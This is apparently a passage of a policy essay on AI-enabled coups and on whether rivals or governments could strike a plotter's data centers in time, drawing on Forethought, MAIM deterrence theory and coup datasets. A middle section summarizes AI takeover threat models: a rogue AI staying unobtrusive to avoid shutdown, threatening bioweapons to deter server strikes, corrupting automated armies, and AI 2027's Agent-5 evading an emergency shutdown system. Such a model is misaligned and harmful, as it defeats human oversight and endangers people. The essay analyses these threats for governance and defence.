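The story assumes that the company can reliably give its AI the goals it wants, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. These two technical assumptions are hard to reconcile, as the scenario acknowledges. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead. Its authors' guesses for the chance that some CEO uses AI to become dictator, by any route, range from 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI itself doesn't take over first.

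A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into the state's autonomous weapons, disable some and use the rest. Hacking so many systems at once may be possible if AI from one project designs most of them in a hurry, because they could share code and therefore weaknesses. In Forethought's example, a president does this after the legislature blocks his plans, then imposes martial law while the military is in disarray.

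Protecting data centers would take less hacking than running a country. The group could leave most of the army alone and concentrate on the aircraft and missiles that could reach its data centers. But hacking would stop only weapons that software controls. A crew that can fly an older aircraft and release its bombs by hand could still attack, and so could a demolition team in a truck.

**Secret build-out.** The last route is to build a private army. It doesn't depend on which weapons the state has bought, and the state's forces stay under their normal commanders during the work. Today such a project is slow and needs many people, any of whom might talk. Forethought expects that AI could do both the design and the manufacturing, which would make the project faster and easier to hide. A head of state or a general could disguise a personal guard as ordinary procurement. Forethought thinks a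 company head would be safer building a dominant industrial business first and converting it to weapons production later.

### A company head with a drone army

In Forethought's example of that plan, the government has several chances to act. The example begins when a company's AI fully automates AI development and the company then replaces all of its employees. Mass layoffs are hard to hide. After them, nobody inside can warn the authorities, so a government that wanted to know what the AI could do would need to ask before then.

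The company then develops years' worth of new technology in months, takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. Everyone can see the factories, but a factory for delivery drones may look much like one for armed drones. Forethought therefore wants oversight to depend on what machinery could produce, regardless of its stated purpose. At this stage the police could occupy the data centers, and the air force could destroy them if robots kept the police out.

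The government in the story notices that the company has become too powerful, but it treats this military threat as a commercial one and tries to break up the monopoly. Complex antitrust cases often take many years, according to Forethought, and a company head could prolong them with subsidiaries, misleading accounts and lobbying.

The attempted breakup prompts the company head to order an army of tiny drones. Until the drones are flying, every armed force in the country answers to the government. Officials with a plan ready could cut the power to the company's data centers as soon as they learned of the order. If they had only a lawsuit, they would have to discover the order, believe it and agree on a response while the drones were being built.

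The drones then neutralize key military and government officials, and the company head takes the title of acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, lists a similar danger, in which thousands of autonomous drones kill government leaders overnight.

Such an attack breaks the chain of command but doesn't give the plotter control of it. An air base a thousand miles away still has its pilots and bombs, and nobody there has become loyal to the company head. The base may lack anyone with the authority to order a strike, and pre-delegation would fill that gap. The weakest point of Forethought's story is that it ends in the capital and leaves out the rest of the armed forces. The plotter would need many more drones, or some way to stop hundreds of bases from responding.

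The surviving commanders would also have to work out who had attacked them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A swarm of unmarked drones over Washington could cause the same confusion. The AI Futures Project observes that a CEO using a loyal AI and an AI using a gullible CEO look basically identical from outside, but confusing these two would matter less than other mistakes about the attacker, because the data centers to hit are the same.

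By this stage a strike might not be enough, because drones already in the air could keep flying without the data centers if they carry their own chips. The group would still lose the AI that plans its operations and runs its factories, and that loss would matter more the longer the fighting continued.

### Whether a few battalions are enough

Forethought's claim that a few battalions can carry out a coup is, if anything, cautious. Its examples include coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon and 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in the 1960s, and by 10 in Ghana in 1981. These numbers were enough because everyone else stayed out of it.

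A group that depends on data centers needs more of the other forces to hold back than soldiers who seize a capital do. Loyal troops must arrive in strength to retake a capital and might have to fight in the streets, while one air unit might be enough to damage a data center. Bombing a data center would also kill fewer people, since it holds few for its size, so a pilot who would never fire on fellow soldiers might agree to do it.

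As an invented example, suppose 50 units are able to hit a data center, and each has a 2 percent chance of disobeying the new rulers and doing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, so the new rulers would probably lose a data center even though they could expect 98 percent of units to tolerate the coup.

But units don't decide independently. Drawing on research on past coups, Davidson thinks soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side, so they go along with the likely winner once the outcome looks settled. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the outcome looks settled, which gives each unit a 0.1 percent chance of attacking, and a 10 percent chance that it looks open, which gives each unit a 20 percent chance. The average chance per unit is still about 2 percent, but the chance of at least one attack falls from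 64 percent to about 14 percent. Plotters who control what the officers hear therefore gain a lot of protection for their data centers, even if they win nobody over to their cause.

Davidson told Filan that a tenth of the military's AI systems would be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other nine-tenths defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. That default would keep the nine-tenths from attacking the plotter's data centers, though it seems prudent for armed robots when nobody knows who the lawful president is. Forethought suggests a rule that would partly avoid this problem by barring the use of autonomous weapons against citizens at home while still allowing it against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. The rule would need to specify in advance whether a data center working for a human plotter counts as a hostile AI system.

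The single disobedient unit also needs bombs, fuel, a way past any air defenses, and knowledge of which buildings matter, and it may have to hit several of them. The new rulers can also make disobedience harder by locking up munitions or grounding all flights. So holding the capital doesn't protect the data centers by itself. The new rulers also have to convince almost every unit within range that resistance is pointless, and keep those units convinced for as long as the new rulers depend on the data centers.

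### AI takeover stories in which someone could bomb the servers

Writers who worry about AI seizing power for itself have thought about the bombing of data centers for longer than those who worry about human plotters, since a rogue AI starts with only the computers it runs on. Their answers also apply to human plotters, with some differences.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman tells Patel that humans could physically destroy a rogue AI's servers until it either had something robust that didn't depend on humans or controlled human society. Until then, he thinks, it might do best to stay unobtrusive, because there are a limited number of giant server farms and people know where they are. It could pretend to work normally while humans built it more computers and robots. If humans eventually automated their armies with AI that it had corrupted, the armies would one day disobey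 their orders.

An AI that had to act sooner could use a threat. Shulman's example is a biological weapon able to kill most people, which needs far less equipment than a nuclear one. He asks whether a government would bomb the server farms if the AI had shown that it could kill the overwhelming majority of the country's citizens. Patel objected that a government should prefer even terrible losses to losing all power to the AI. Shulman replied that the government would weigh certain death now against promises that might be true, and that many leaders would hesitate. In his scenario, the threat would hold off countermeasures while the AI built something more durable, but he doesn't claim that the threat alone would be enough for a takeover.

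In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers the objection that people could just unplug the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, since humans could attack the few places where most servers are. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent it, making a deal with a government, or building up enough destructive power that people would hesitate to attack. He compares the last case to the many fairly small countries that others hesitate to attack today.

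A head of state already has everything on that list when the plot begins, whereas a rogue AI might need months of deception to obtain it. The state owns territory, has armed guards and can call anyone who attacks its data centers a terrorist. A company head is in between, with property and lawyers but no army.

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-5 could plausibly launch an overt coup by December 2027, but humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains influence slowly by giving officials excellent advice. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The following year, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the generals give it a much larger role. Officials had agreed in August 2027 to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers where anything suspicious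 happened, but it doesn't save them because Agent-5 makes sure that nothing looks suspicious enough.

If a human group reasoned in the same way, the vulnerability of its data centers would only delay the coup until the group controlled the people who could strike them. That supports the second reply and weakens the first. Moving within days would leave most bombers under other people's control, but waiting to control the bombers would give others months or years to discover the plot. A plotter could avoid this trade-off only by taking control both quickly and secretly, most likely by hacking.

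### Foreign forces and the inherited deterrent

Seizing a capital does not give a group command of foreign forces. French troops restored Gabon's president to power within days after 150 soldiers overthrew him. No foreign force could do the same in Washington or Beijing, partly because the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

A group that takes over a nuclear state may inherit its nuclear weapons, and any government that bombed the group's data centers would then risk nuclear retaliation. Shulman makes the same argument about a rogue AI with biological weapons, but the AI would have to make its weapons first, while a human group could take over an existing arsenal whose threat other governments already understand.

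When the group gets this protection depends on who is in it. A head of state has it from the beginning. A general has it early if the plot includes the officers in charge of the nuclear forces. A company head gets it last, when those officers accept a new commander, unless AI secretly loyal to the company head helps run the weapons.

The data centers might have some protection even before the group seizing power controls any warheads. If China bombed a site in Texas halfway through a coup, the lawful American government might see an attack on the United States and retaliate, although the bombing was meant to save it. The government could avoid that danger by asking for the strike. But if it could still negotiate with Beijing, it could probably also have the site's power cut without a strike.

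The inherited deterrent might be weaker than the original. The officers who launch the missiles might refuse to do so for a usurper, and a foreign government might bet on their refusal. That would be a frightening bet, and it would get riskier as the new ruler replaced the officers. A human ruler might also hesitate to start a nuclear war for fear of dying in it. Shulman suggests that mutual destruction might not deter a rogue AI much, since it may not mind losing individual copies of itself as long as some survive with the means to rebuild. A dictator's threat to start a nuclear war over a data center would be less believable than such an AI's, although a dictator who lost the data center might lose power and perhaps be killed anyway.

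The deterrent also covers some places better than others. The United States' thousands of nuclear weapons did not prevent Iran from striking Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026. A company head who relied on compute in a small foreign country would be more exposed than one whose machines were all in Virginia. Quiet sabotage is harder to deter than an open strike because the victim may not know whom to punish.

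Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks sufficiently strong AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence. If the group has the strongest AI, it might neutralize the arsenals of anyone able to attack it. If a foreign rival is ahead, the missiles the group inherited may not protect its data centers for long.

In the scenarios, foreign rivals mostly end up bargaining rather than attacking. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan an attack on Chinese data centers, but two months later the researchers and executives who argue against slowing down treat both sabotage and a last-minute treaty as extreme and unlikely. China's AI later makes a secret deal with Agent-5. In the AI Futures Project's story about the CEO, China negotiates with him over how to divide the Earth and space, and other countries accept his gifts of technology. By the time these rivals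 understand who is in charge, he has more to offer them and more to threaten them with.

According to Forethought, rapid AI progress might give one country such extreme dominance that whoever seized power there could eventually control the rest of the world. Foreign governments would then be the last ones able to strike, but only for a limited time. Some might lose that ability sooner than they realized. For example, if an ally's air force bought autonomous aircraft designed with the leading company's AI, those aircraft could have the same secret loyalties as the leading country's own.

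## Deterrence theory on whether rivals would detect and strike in time

Foreign governments may be the last ones able to strike a plotter's data centers. Whether they would act in time depends on how well they can follow another country's AI projects and how much they would risk to stop one. The main theory on this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. It concerns rival states racing to build superintelligence and has little to do with coups, but some of its reasoning applies to them.

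### How the threat works

MAIM assumes that countries would fear a rival that alone had superintelligence, because it might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them and might even neutralize their nuclear forces. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that promises of good behavior wouldn't help, since an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia, for example. Under MAIM, rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and they would carry out the threat if they had to.

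MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower held back its nuclear weapons because the other would have destroyed it in return. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens preemption before superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

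Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what a country might do, from the mildest step to the most extreme. (Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and "ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. Sabotage that nobody admits to, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections
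3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across much of the country

Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. A country would probably start near the top of the list and wait to see whether its rival backed down, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. That caution makes sense if the rival is a year from finishing its superintelligence, but it would be a handicap in a fast coup. A government that waited a week after each step would reach missiles three weeks after its first cyberattack.

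The threat works only if rivals can see roughly how far a project has progressed, find its machines and reach them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the machines are exposed enough today, since frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and security at most AI labs is lax. Under MAIM's proposals for keeping data centers exposed, countries would open them to some form of inspection, build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that rivals would find alarming.

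### What carries over to a coup

A missile does the same damage to a data center whether a lawful president or a usurper controls the AI inside.

The threat of a strike deters a company head plotting a coup less well than it deters a state. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, by one of MAIM's authors, states that powerful nations can deter each other but that robust deterrence doesn't work on nonstate actors. The remark is about keeping AI chips away from dangerous groups, but a company head plotting a coup is a nonstate actor too. Someone who already faces prison or death if the plot fails has little more to lose if a missile hits the servers. The threat might still discourage a plotter who hasn't started, because it makes success less likely.

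Monitoring designed for MAIM would also miss much of the evidence of a planned coup, because a coup depends on whom the AI obeys and foreign spies would be looking for a jump in what a country's AI can do. A Chinese agency that stole the complete plans for an American training run might learn that the run would produce superintelligence, but not that the superintelligence would be secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

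Even a foreign government that understood the plot might have no reason to stop it. Under MAIM, a country attacks because it expects to be at another country's mercy. An illegal change of government in the United States doesn't pose that threat by itself, and China might welcome a distracted United States or a dictator indebted to it. A rival would have reason to attack only if the plotters' AI also seemed likely to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

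Stealing the AI may be a safer way for the foreign government to protect itself. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal the weights of American models if it wanted them, which they give as one reason to doubt that the United States would ever gain a commanding lead. A stolen copy would help China keep up with the usurper's AI, but it would not help the Americans living under the usurper.

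A government facing a plot by one of its own companies is in a much better position than a foreign rival, because a police raid won't provoke nuclear retaliation. Most of the dangers that deterrence theorists worry about are therefore absent, but they all apply if the plotter is the head of state.

### Whether rivals could see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most detailed case that rivals would misjudge each other's progress. Chips, compute and data centers are the easiest to count, but new algorithms and better ways of learning from data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost far less to develop than America's leading models, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them.

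Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts that outpace intelligence reports, and that an agency would have to watch many labs at once, some with several sites. At least a dozen U.S. labs were building frontier models when he wrote. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it. And a country that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false reports that understate its AI progress.

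These difficulties can lead to two opposite mistakes. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. In the other, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence before anyone tries to stop it.

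Delaney expects China to notice an intelligence explosion in time. It would be fast by historical standards, but Delaney thinks it would probably be slow enough to detect, especially early on, and American security is too weak to keep Chinese spies out. China might miss an extremely fast explosion, while a very slow one might never put the United States far enough ahead to be worth attacking. If it took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected breakthrough could still surprise China, though progress has been fairly steady so far.

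Hendrycks and Khoja give much the same answer to David Abecassis, another critic, who argued that AI doing AI research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years. Published estimates support that range unless a country has already stockpiled an enormous number of chips.

But a government can't use all of those months if it wants good evidence before it attacks, because the clearest evidence of an accelerating explosion comes last. Leaders want to be sure before they bomb a nuclear power, but in the earlier example where the pace kept doubling, an observer who waited for the final stage had only eleven days left.

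Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR called its estimate of the speed-up there highly uncertain. A foreign agency might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would struggle to produce an estimate as good. It could probably tell that something unusual was happening, but it would have much more trouble telling how many weeks it had left to act.

### The missing red line

Even a rival with perfect information would have to decide how much progress is too much. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven things that made MAD work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable trigger, an attack that others can see coming, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether a country could still retaliate after being attacked, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether countries can keep control of the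 weapon.

The lack of a trigger matters most for timing. Unlike a hundred incoming missiles, a training run 20 percent larger than the last one is normal activity. A country could therefore approach superintelligence through what deterrence theorists call salami slicing, a series of small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM has a red line, which is a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. If a state can't make its red line clear in words, it can do so with a small act of sabotage.

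The vagueness may well discourage a cautious government from racing, but it also makes it hard for the person who has to order a strike to know whether the moment has come. If advisers disagree about whether the other side has crossed the line, the decision will probably be delayed, which is how the strike came too late in the opening section's ambiguous case.

Full automation of AI research is also a less definite threshold than it sounds. If AI does everything except approve the largest experiments, the company hasn't crossed the threshold because a human is still involved, but its research may be nearly as fast as fully automated research.

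Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if full automation turned out to be too close to superintelligence, better inspections would let countries agree on an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. That would give a striker more time, but crossing an earlier line would be weaker evidence of danger, so leaders may find it harder to justify an attack.

### Whether anyone would dare

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a threat to attack American data centers would be believable. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States warned that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even the mildest step on Delaney's list would be a grave risk for China. China's leaders might prefer possible domination by an American superintelligence to probable war. They also couldn't be confident that sabotage would work, since the United States could rebuild or move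 its training elsewhere.

Current norms also make a strike less likely. Training a large AI model is an ordinary business activity today, and a missile strike on a data center would be seen as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right over ten or twenty years, but leaders facing a coup within the next year would have to decide with the attitudes they have now.

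Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND and quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a country loses about as much by giving up an AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the program, because protecting it takes money and effort, and that a country that hardened its data centers and refused to negotiate would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions. The second point also applies to coups, since a company that suddenly surrounded its servers with armed guards would give its own government a reason to investigate.

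### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney quantifies the dispute. The argument for MAIM has three main claims. For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the country in the lead and China as the one that might attack.

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will attack, and delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
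| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. This is Delaney's probability that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, and perhaps by much longer. Cyberattacks alone might cause the delay, so the 25 percent isn't the probability of a missile strike, let alone the probability that a strike would stop a coup in time.

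The first two claims alone multiply to 42 percent, so Delaney thinks China is quite likely to do serious damage to American AI but considerably less likely to make the United States give up. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If all three claims are given 80 percent, the product is 51 percent, and if they are given 50 percent, it is 12.5 percent.

The six-month delay would matter against a coup only if the attack came early enough. It could ruin a plot that still depended on finishing the AI, and might give investigators time to find the plotters, but it would accomplish little against a group that already had an AI good enough for the job. That group's opponents would have to stop the AI from running within the few days of the takeover. They wouldn't need the third claim to be true, though, because once the machines have stopped, it doesn't matter whether the plotters agree to back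 down.

### Data centers built within the rival's reach

Under MAIM, countries are vulnerable because data centers happen to be easy to damage, whereas Plan A, a proposed treaty between the United States and China, would make countries vulnerable on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

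The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and put them all in data centers that both sides can audit.

They would also need a way to undo the buildup of chips if the deal collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains why in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Countries that resumed racing would have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped, so the race would be much faster than the one the treaty had prevented. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails.

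Under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), as Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would put its own in Canada. If China found the United States cheating, it would stop sending the "continue" messages that American chips need, and destroy the data centers.

This would shorten every delay a striker faces, because auditors would constantly look for violations, the treaty would already define them, and the targets would be close to the other side's forces. It would also take away some of a head of state's biggest advantages in a self-coup, because an American president couldn't easily use the American air force to protect servers in Mongolia.

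China would have promised to act against treaty violations, but a coup might not violate the treaty. Plan A eventually pauses AI development at systems that outperform top human experts, which is roughly the level at which Forethought thinks an AI-enabled coup becomes possible. A US president who used only permitted AI could therefore become a dictator without breaking the treaty. Beijing could still shut down America's computers by withholding "continue" messages, but it would have no duty to do so, and the new dictator would have a strong incentive to offer it something to keep sending them.

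Under Plan A, companies would also have to publish how they train their AI, which should make secret loyalties harder to insert, and several companies in several countries would have AI of similar ability. These protections would probably do more to prevent a coup than the threat to destroy data centers.

### Forethought's objections to MACD

With so many chips in place, an intelligence explosion might last only days, so MACD has to work that quickly. Forethought doubts that MACD can, for three reasons.

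A party secretly breaking an agreement would try to fool the inspectors, perhaps by tampering with their equipment, and it might have millions of AIs as good as human experts looking for weaknesses. Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work. Rodriguez and Cox are more optimistic about the basic task of monitoring compute. About 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that countries could declare, and monitoring equipment might add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new one. But finding the chips is easier than knowing what they are computing, so a secret intelligence explosion could take place in a known data center. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI 2040 project acknowledges many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist yet, although its scenario has them working worldwide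 within about three years.

Forethought proposes keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centers and out of the surrounding region, so that rivals could destroy a cheater's compute before the cheater could defend it. That might work for two countries, but it gets harder with three. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centers within American reach and others within China's. The United States could not stop a European intelligence explosion by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centers within Chinese reach, and China might prefer to join Europe's intelligence explosion.

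Forethought worries most about whether a rival would choose to strike. Under MAD, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, which kept the peace in the Cold War. Under MACD, each side is supposed to attack a cheater's data centers, but the same fear would protect the cheater, because the attacker knows that the cheater would destroy the attacker's data centers in return.

If China discovers that the United States has cheated, it can destroy the American data centers and lose its own as well, or it can join the race, in which case both countries keep theirs. Destruction might even leave China further behind. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Both also keep older chips in storage, out of the arrangement's reach, and the United States has 80 percent of those while China has 8 percent. If both countries lost their data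 centers, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. The United States might also have copied its improved AI to safety before the missiles landed.

The cheater's chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed along with its data centers, because it could soon use them to replace the data centers. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of a country's industry. The only good reason to go ahead would be a firm belief that a fast intelligence explosion might end with AI taking over. Even if the presidents who signed the treaty held that belief, their successors may not.

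This objection is convincing for a treaty between superpowers but much weaker for a government facing one rogue company, because the government would have to sacrifice only that company's data centers and perhaps some services that depend on them. But the longer the government waited, the more of the economy would run on the company's AI, and the more the government's choice would resemble the one facing China.

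### Letting machines order the strike

Forethought suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, a possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb a country's data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. This would be the most extreme form of pre-delegation. It would cut the decision delay to almost nothing, and a cheater could no longer hope that the other side would hesitate.

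Friedman argues that making data centers deliberately vulnerable could itself cause a crisis, because it might encourage countries to strike first, seize the sites, or destroy them in a false alarm. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can wait and check a warning, because the submarines would survive an attack. Data centers next to a rival's army might not, so their owner may feel pressure to use them before they are lost, without checking whether the warning is a mistake.

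The danger from false alarms accumulates over a long treaty. The table uses invented rates and covers two countries with automated systems under a ten-year treaty, where every false alarm leads to a strike.

| Chance of a false alarm, per country per year | Chance of at least one mistaken strike in ten years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Suppose the machines have a 1 percent false-alarm rate and human reviewers would catch nine false alarms out of ten. Removing the reviewers then raises the chance of a mistaken strike from 2 percent to 18 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a real violation that the reviewers would be too slow to answer, automation would be worth it only if leaving that violation unanswered were at least 1.6 times as bad as destroying most of two economies by accident. Someone who expects the violation to end in a permanent world dictatorship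 might accept that trade-off, but it would look terrible to someone who expects an intelligence explosion to take a year.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that an automatic response might deter a country from ever cheating. It also leaves out the danger that two automated systems would trigger each other. If a Chinese system bombed Mongolia by mistake, the American system might treat the bombing as the start of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and bomb Canada.

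Automation wouldn't remove the incentive to strike first, either. Forethought expects a cheater to prepare to destroy the other side's data centers as soon as its own secret project is discovered. If the cheater knew discovery would bring instant bombing, it would have a reason to attack before then. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds a similar problem in a simple game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. The game shows where these incentives lead under its assumptions about what each country wants, but it can't show how long a real government would hesitate.

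A safer compromise would be to automate only what people can undo. If a system withheld the "continue" messages by mistake, the chips would stop for a few hours and then start again. While the chips were stopped, leaders could decide whether to bomb the data centers. The shutdown would fail if the cheater had secretly disabled the mechanism, but chips that kept running without permission would be strong evidence of cheating, so leaders could decide with more confidence.

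None of this would transfer easily to a coup. A machine might be able to detect a forbidden training run, but recognizing an illegitimate seizure of power can require judging who the lawful president is, and courts and generals may disagree about that. Plotters would also have reason to hack a system with standing authority to bomb data centers. If they succeeded, they could use it against the companies and agencies whose AI might have helped to stop them.

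### American planning for strikes

Officials could remove some of the decision delay, without handing anything to machines, by thinking through the choice beforehand. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might halt a Chinese AGI project.

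The interventions under consideration include bombing, which is mainly why the study drew attention, for example in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. At an online event in early September 2026, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

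Of CNAS's suggestions, agreeing in advance on what evidence is enough would help most with timing, because officials could then spend a crisis checking for that evidence instead of arguing about the standard. CNAS also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which should speed up detection. But the study warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, in which case the agreed evidence might never appear clearly. It also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If so, a government that missed the arrival of AGI might still have time to respond.

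All these plans target Chinese data centers. An exercise about an American company would be cheaper and less frightening, since the players could start by getting court orders and shutting off the power, and many of the same officials could take part. It wouldn't help against a president trying to seize power, who would control the agencies that hold the plans.

Another approach, which RAND calls AGI Rideout, would focus less on stopping a rival's AI and more on surviving what the rival does with it. It includes developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Such defenses could also slow a coup, for example by making the armed forces harder to hack, and so leave more time for a strike. But the strategy would also make the AI industry more resilient, and if that meant better-protected data centers, any that a plotter controlled would be harder to strike too.

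## What the record of coups shows about speed

Ordinary coups are the best guide to how long the overt phase of a takeover might last, and some of the best-known attempts ended within a day. In one, pilots loyal to the government bombed the plotters' main air base.

### What the datasets count

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. The attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts in the dataset, 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. A later tabulation of the same data, in *Coups and regimes*, has 491 attempts and almost exactly the same success rate.

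The definition leaves out two of the three kinds of people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup: heads of AI companies, who aren't part of the state, and heads of state, who can't overthrow themselves. Powell and Thyne therefore removed 52 self-coups that earlier researchers had included. They also left out plots that never came into the open, because reports of them are unreliable and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The success rate of about half therefore applies only to plots that survived the preparation phase.

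The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois includes plots that never reached an attempt. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Attempts succeeded 54 percent of the time, but the rate falls to 41 percent if conspiracies count as failures. Even that is probably too high, since it leaves out undiscovered plots that the plotters abandoned.

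Heads of state succeed much more often. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, of which more than four in five succeeded. Leaders presumably try when they expect to succeed, so a randomly chosen president would do worse. Still, sitting leaders have the best record of any plotters, and they are also the ones domestic forces would find hardest to strike. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) found 147 self-coups by national leaders between 1950 and 2022, excluding gradual takeovers, which may have no short overt phase to measure.

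None of these figures shows how long a coup typically takes. *Powell-Thyne coup data* gives a single date for each attempt, the Cline Center records the day of each event, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) records the day each coup began.

The seven-day rule doesn't measure how long a coup takes either. Powell and Thyne chose it because many earlier researchers had used it, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. When soldiers attempted a coup in Niger on August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne added it to their data at once but allowed up to a week before recording the outcome. The Center for Systemic Peace requires a month in power. If a new regime fell on its tenth day because its data centers were struck, the coup would be a success in Powell and Thyne's dataset and a failure in the Center's.

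### Why officers change sides so fast

*Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) argues that coups can end quickly because officers try to join the side they expect others to join. It draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) contrasts this theory with two older ones, which treat a coup as a battle won by the stronger side or as an election among officers won by the more popular side. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers', so they tried to guess what everyone else would do.

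Game theorists call this a coordination game. As an invented example, suppose an officer values the possible results as follows:

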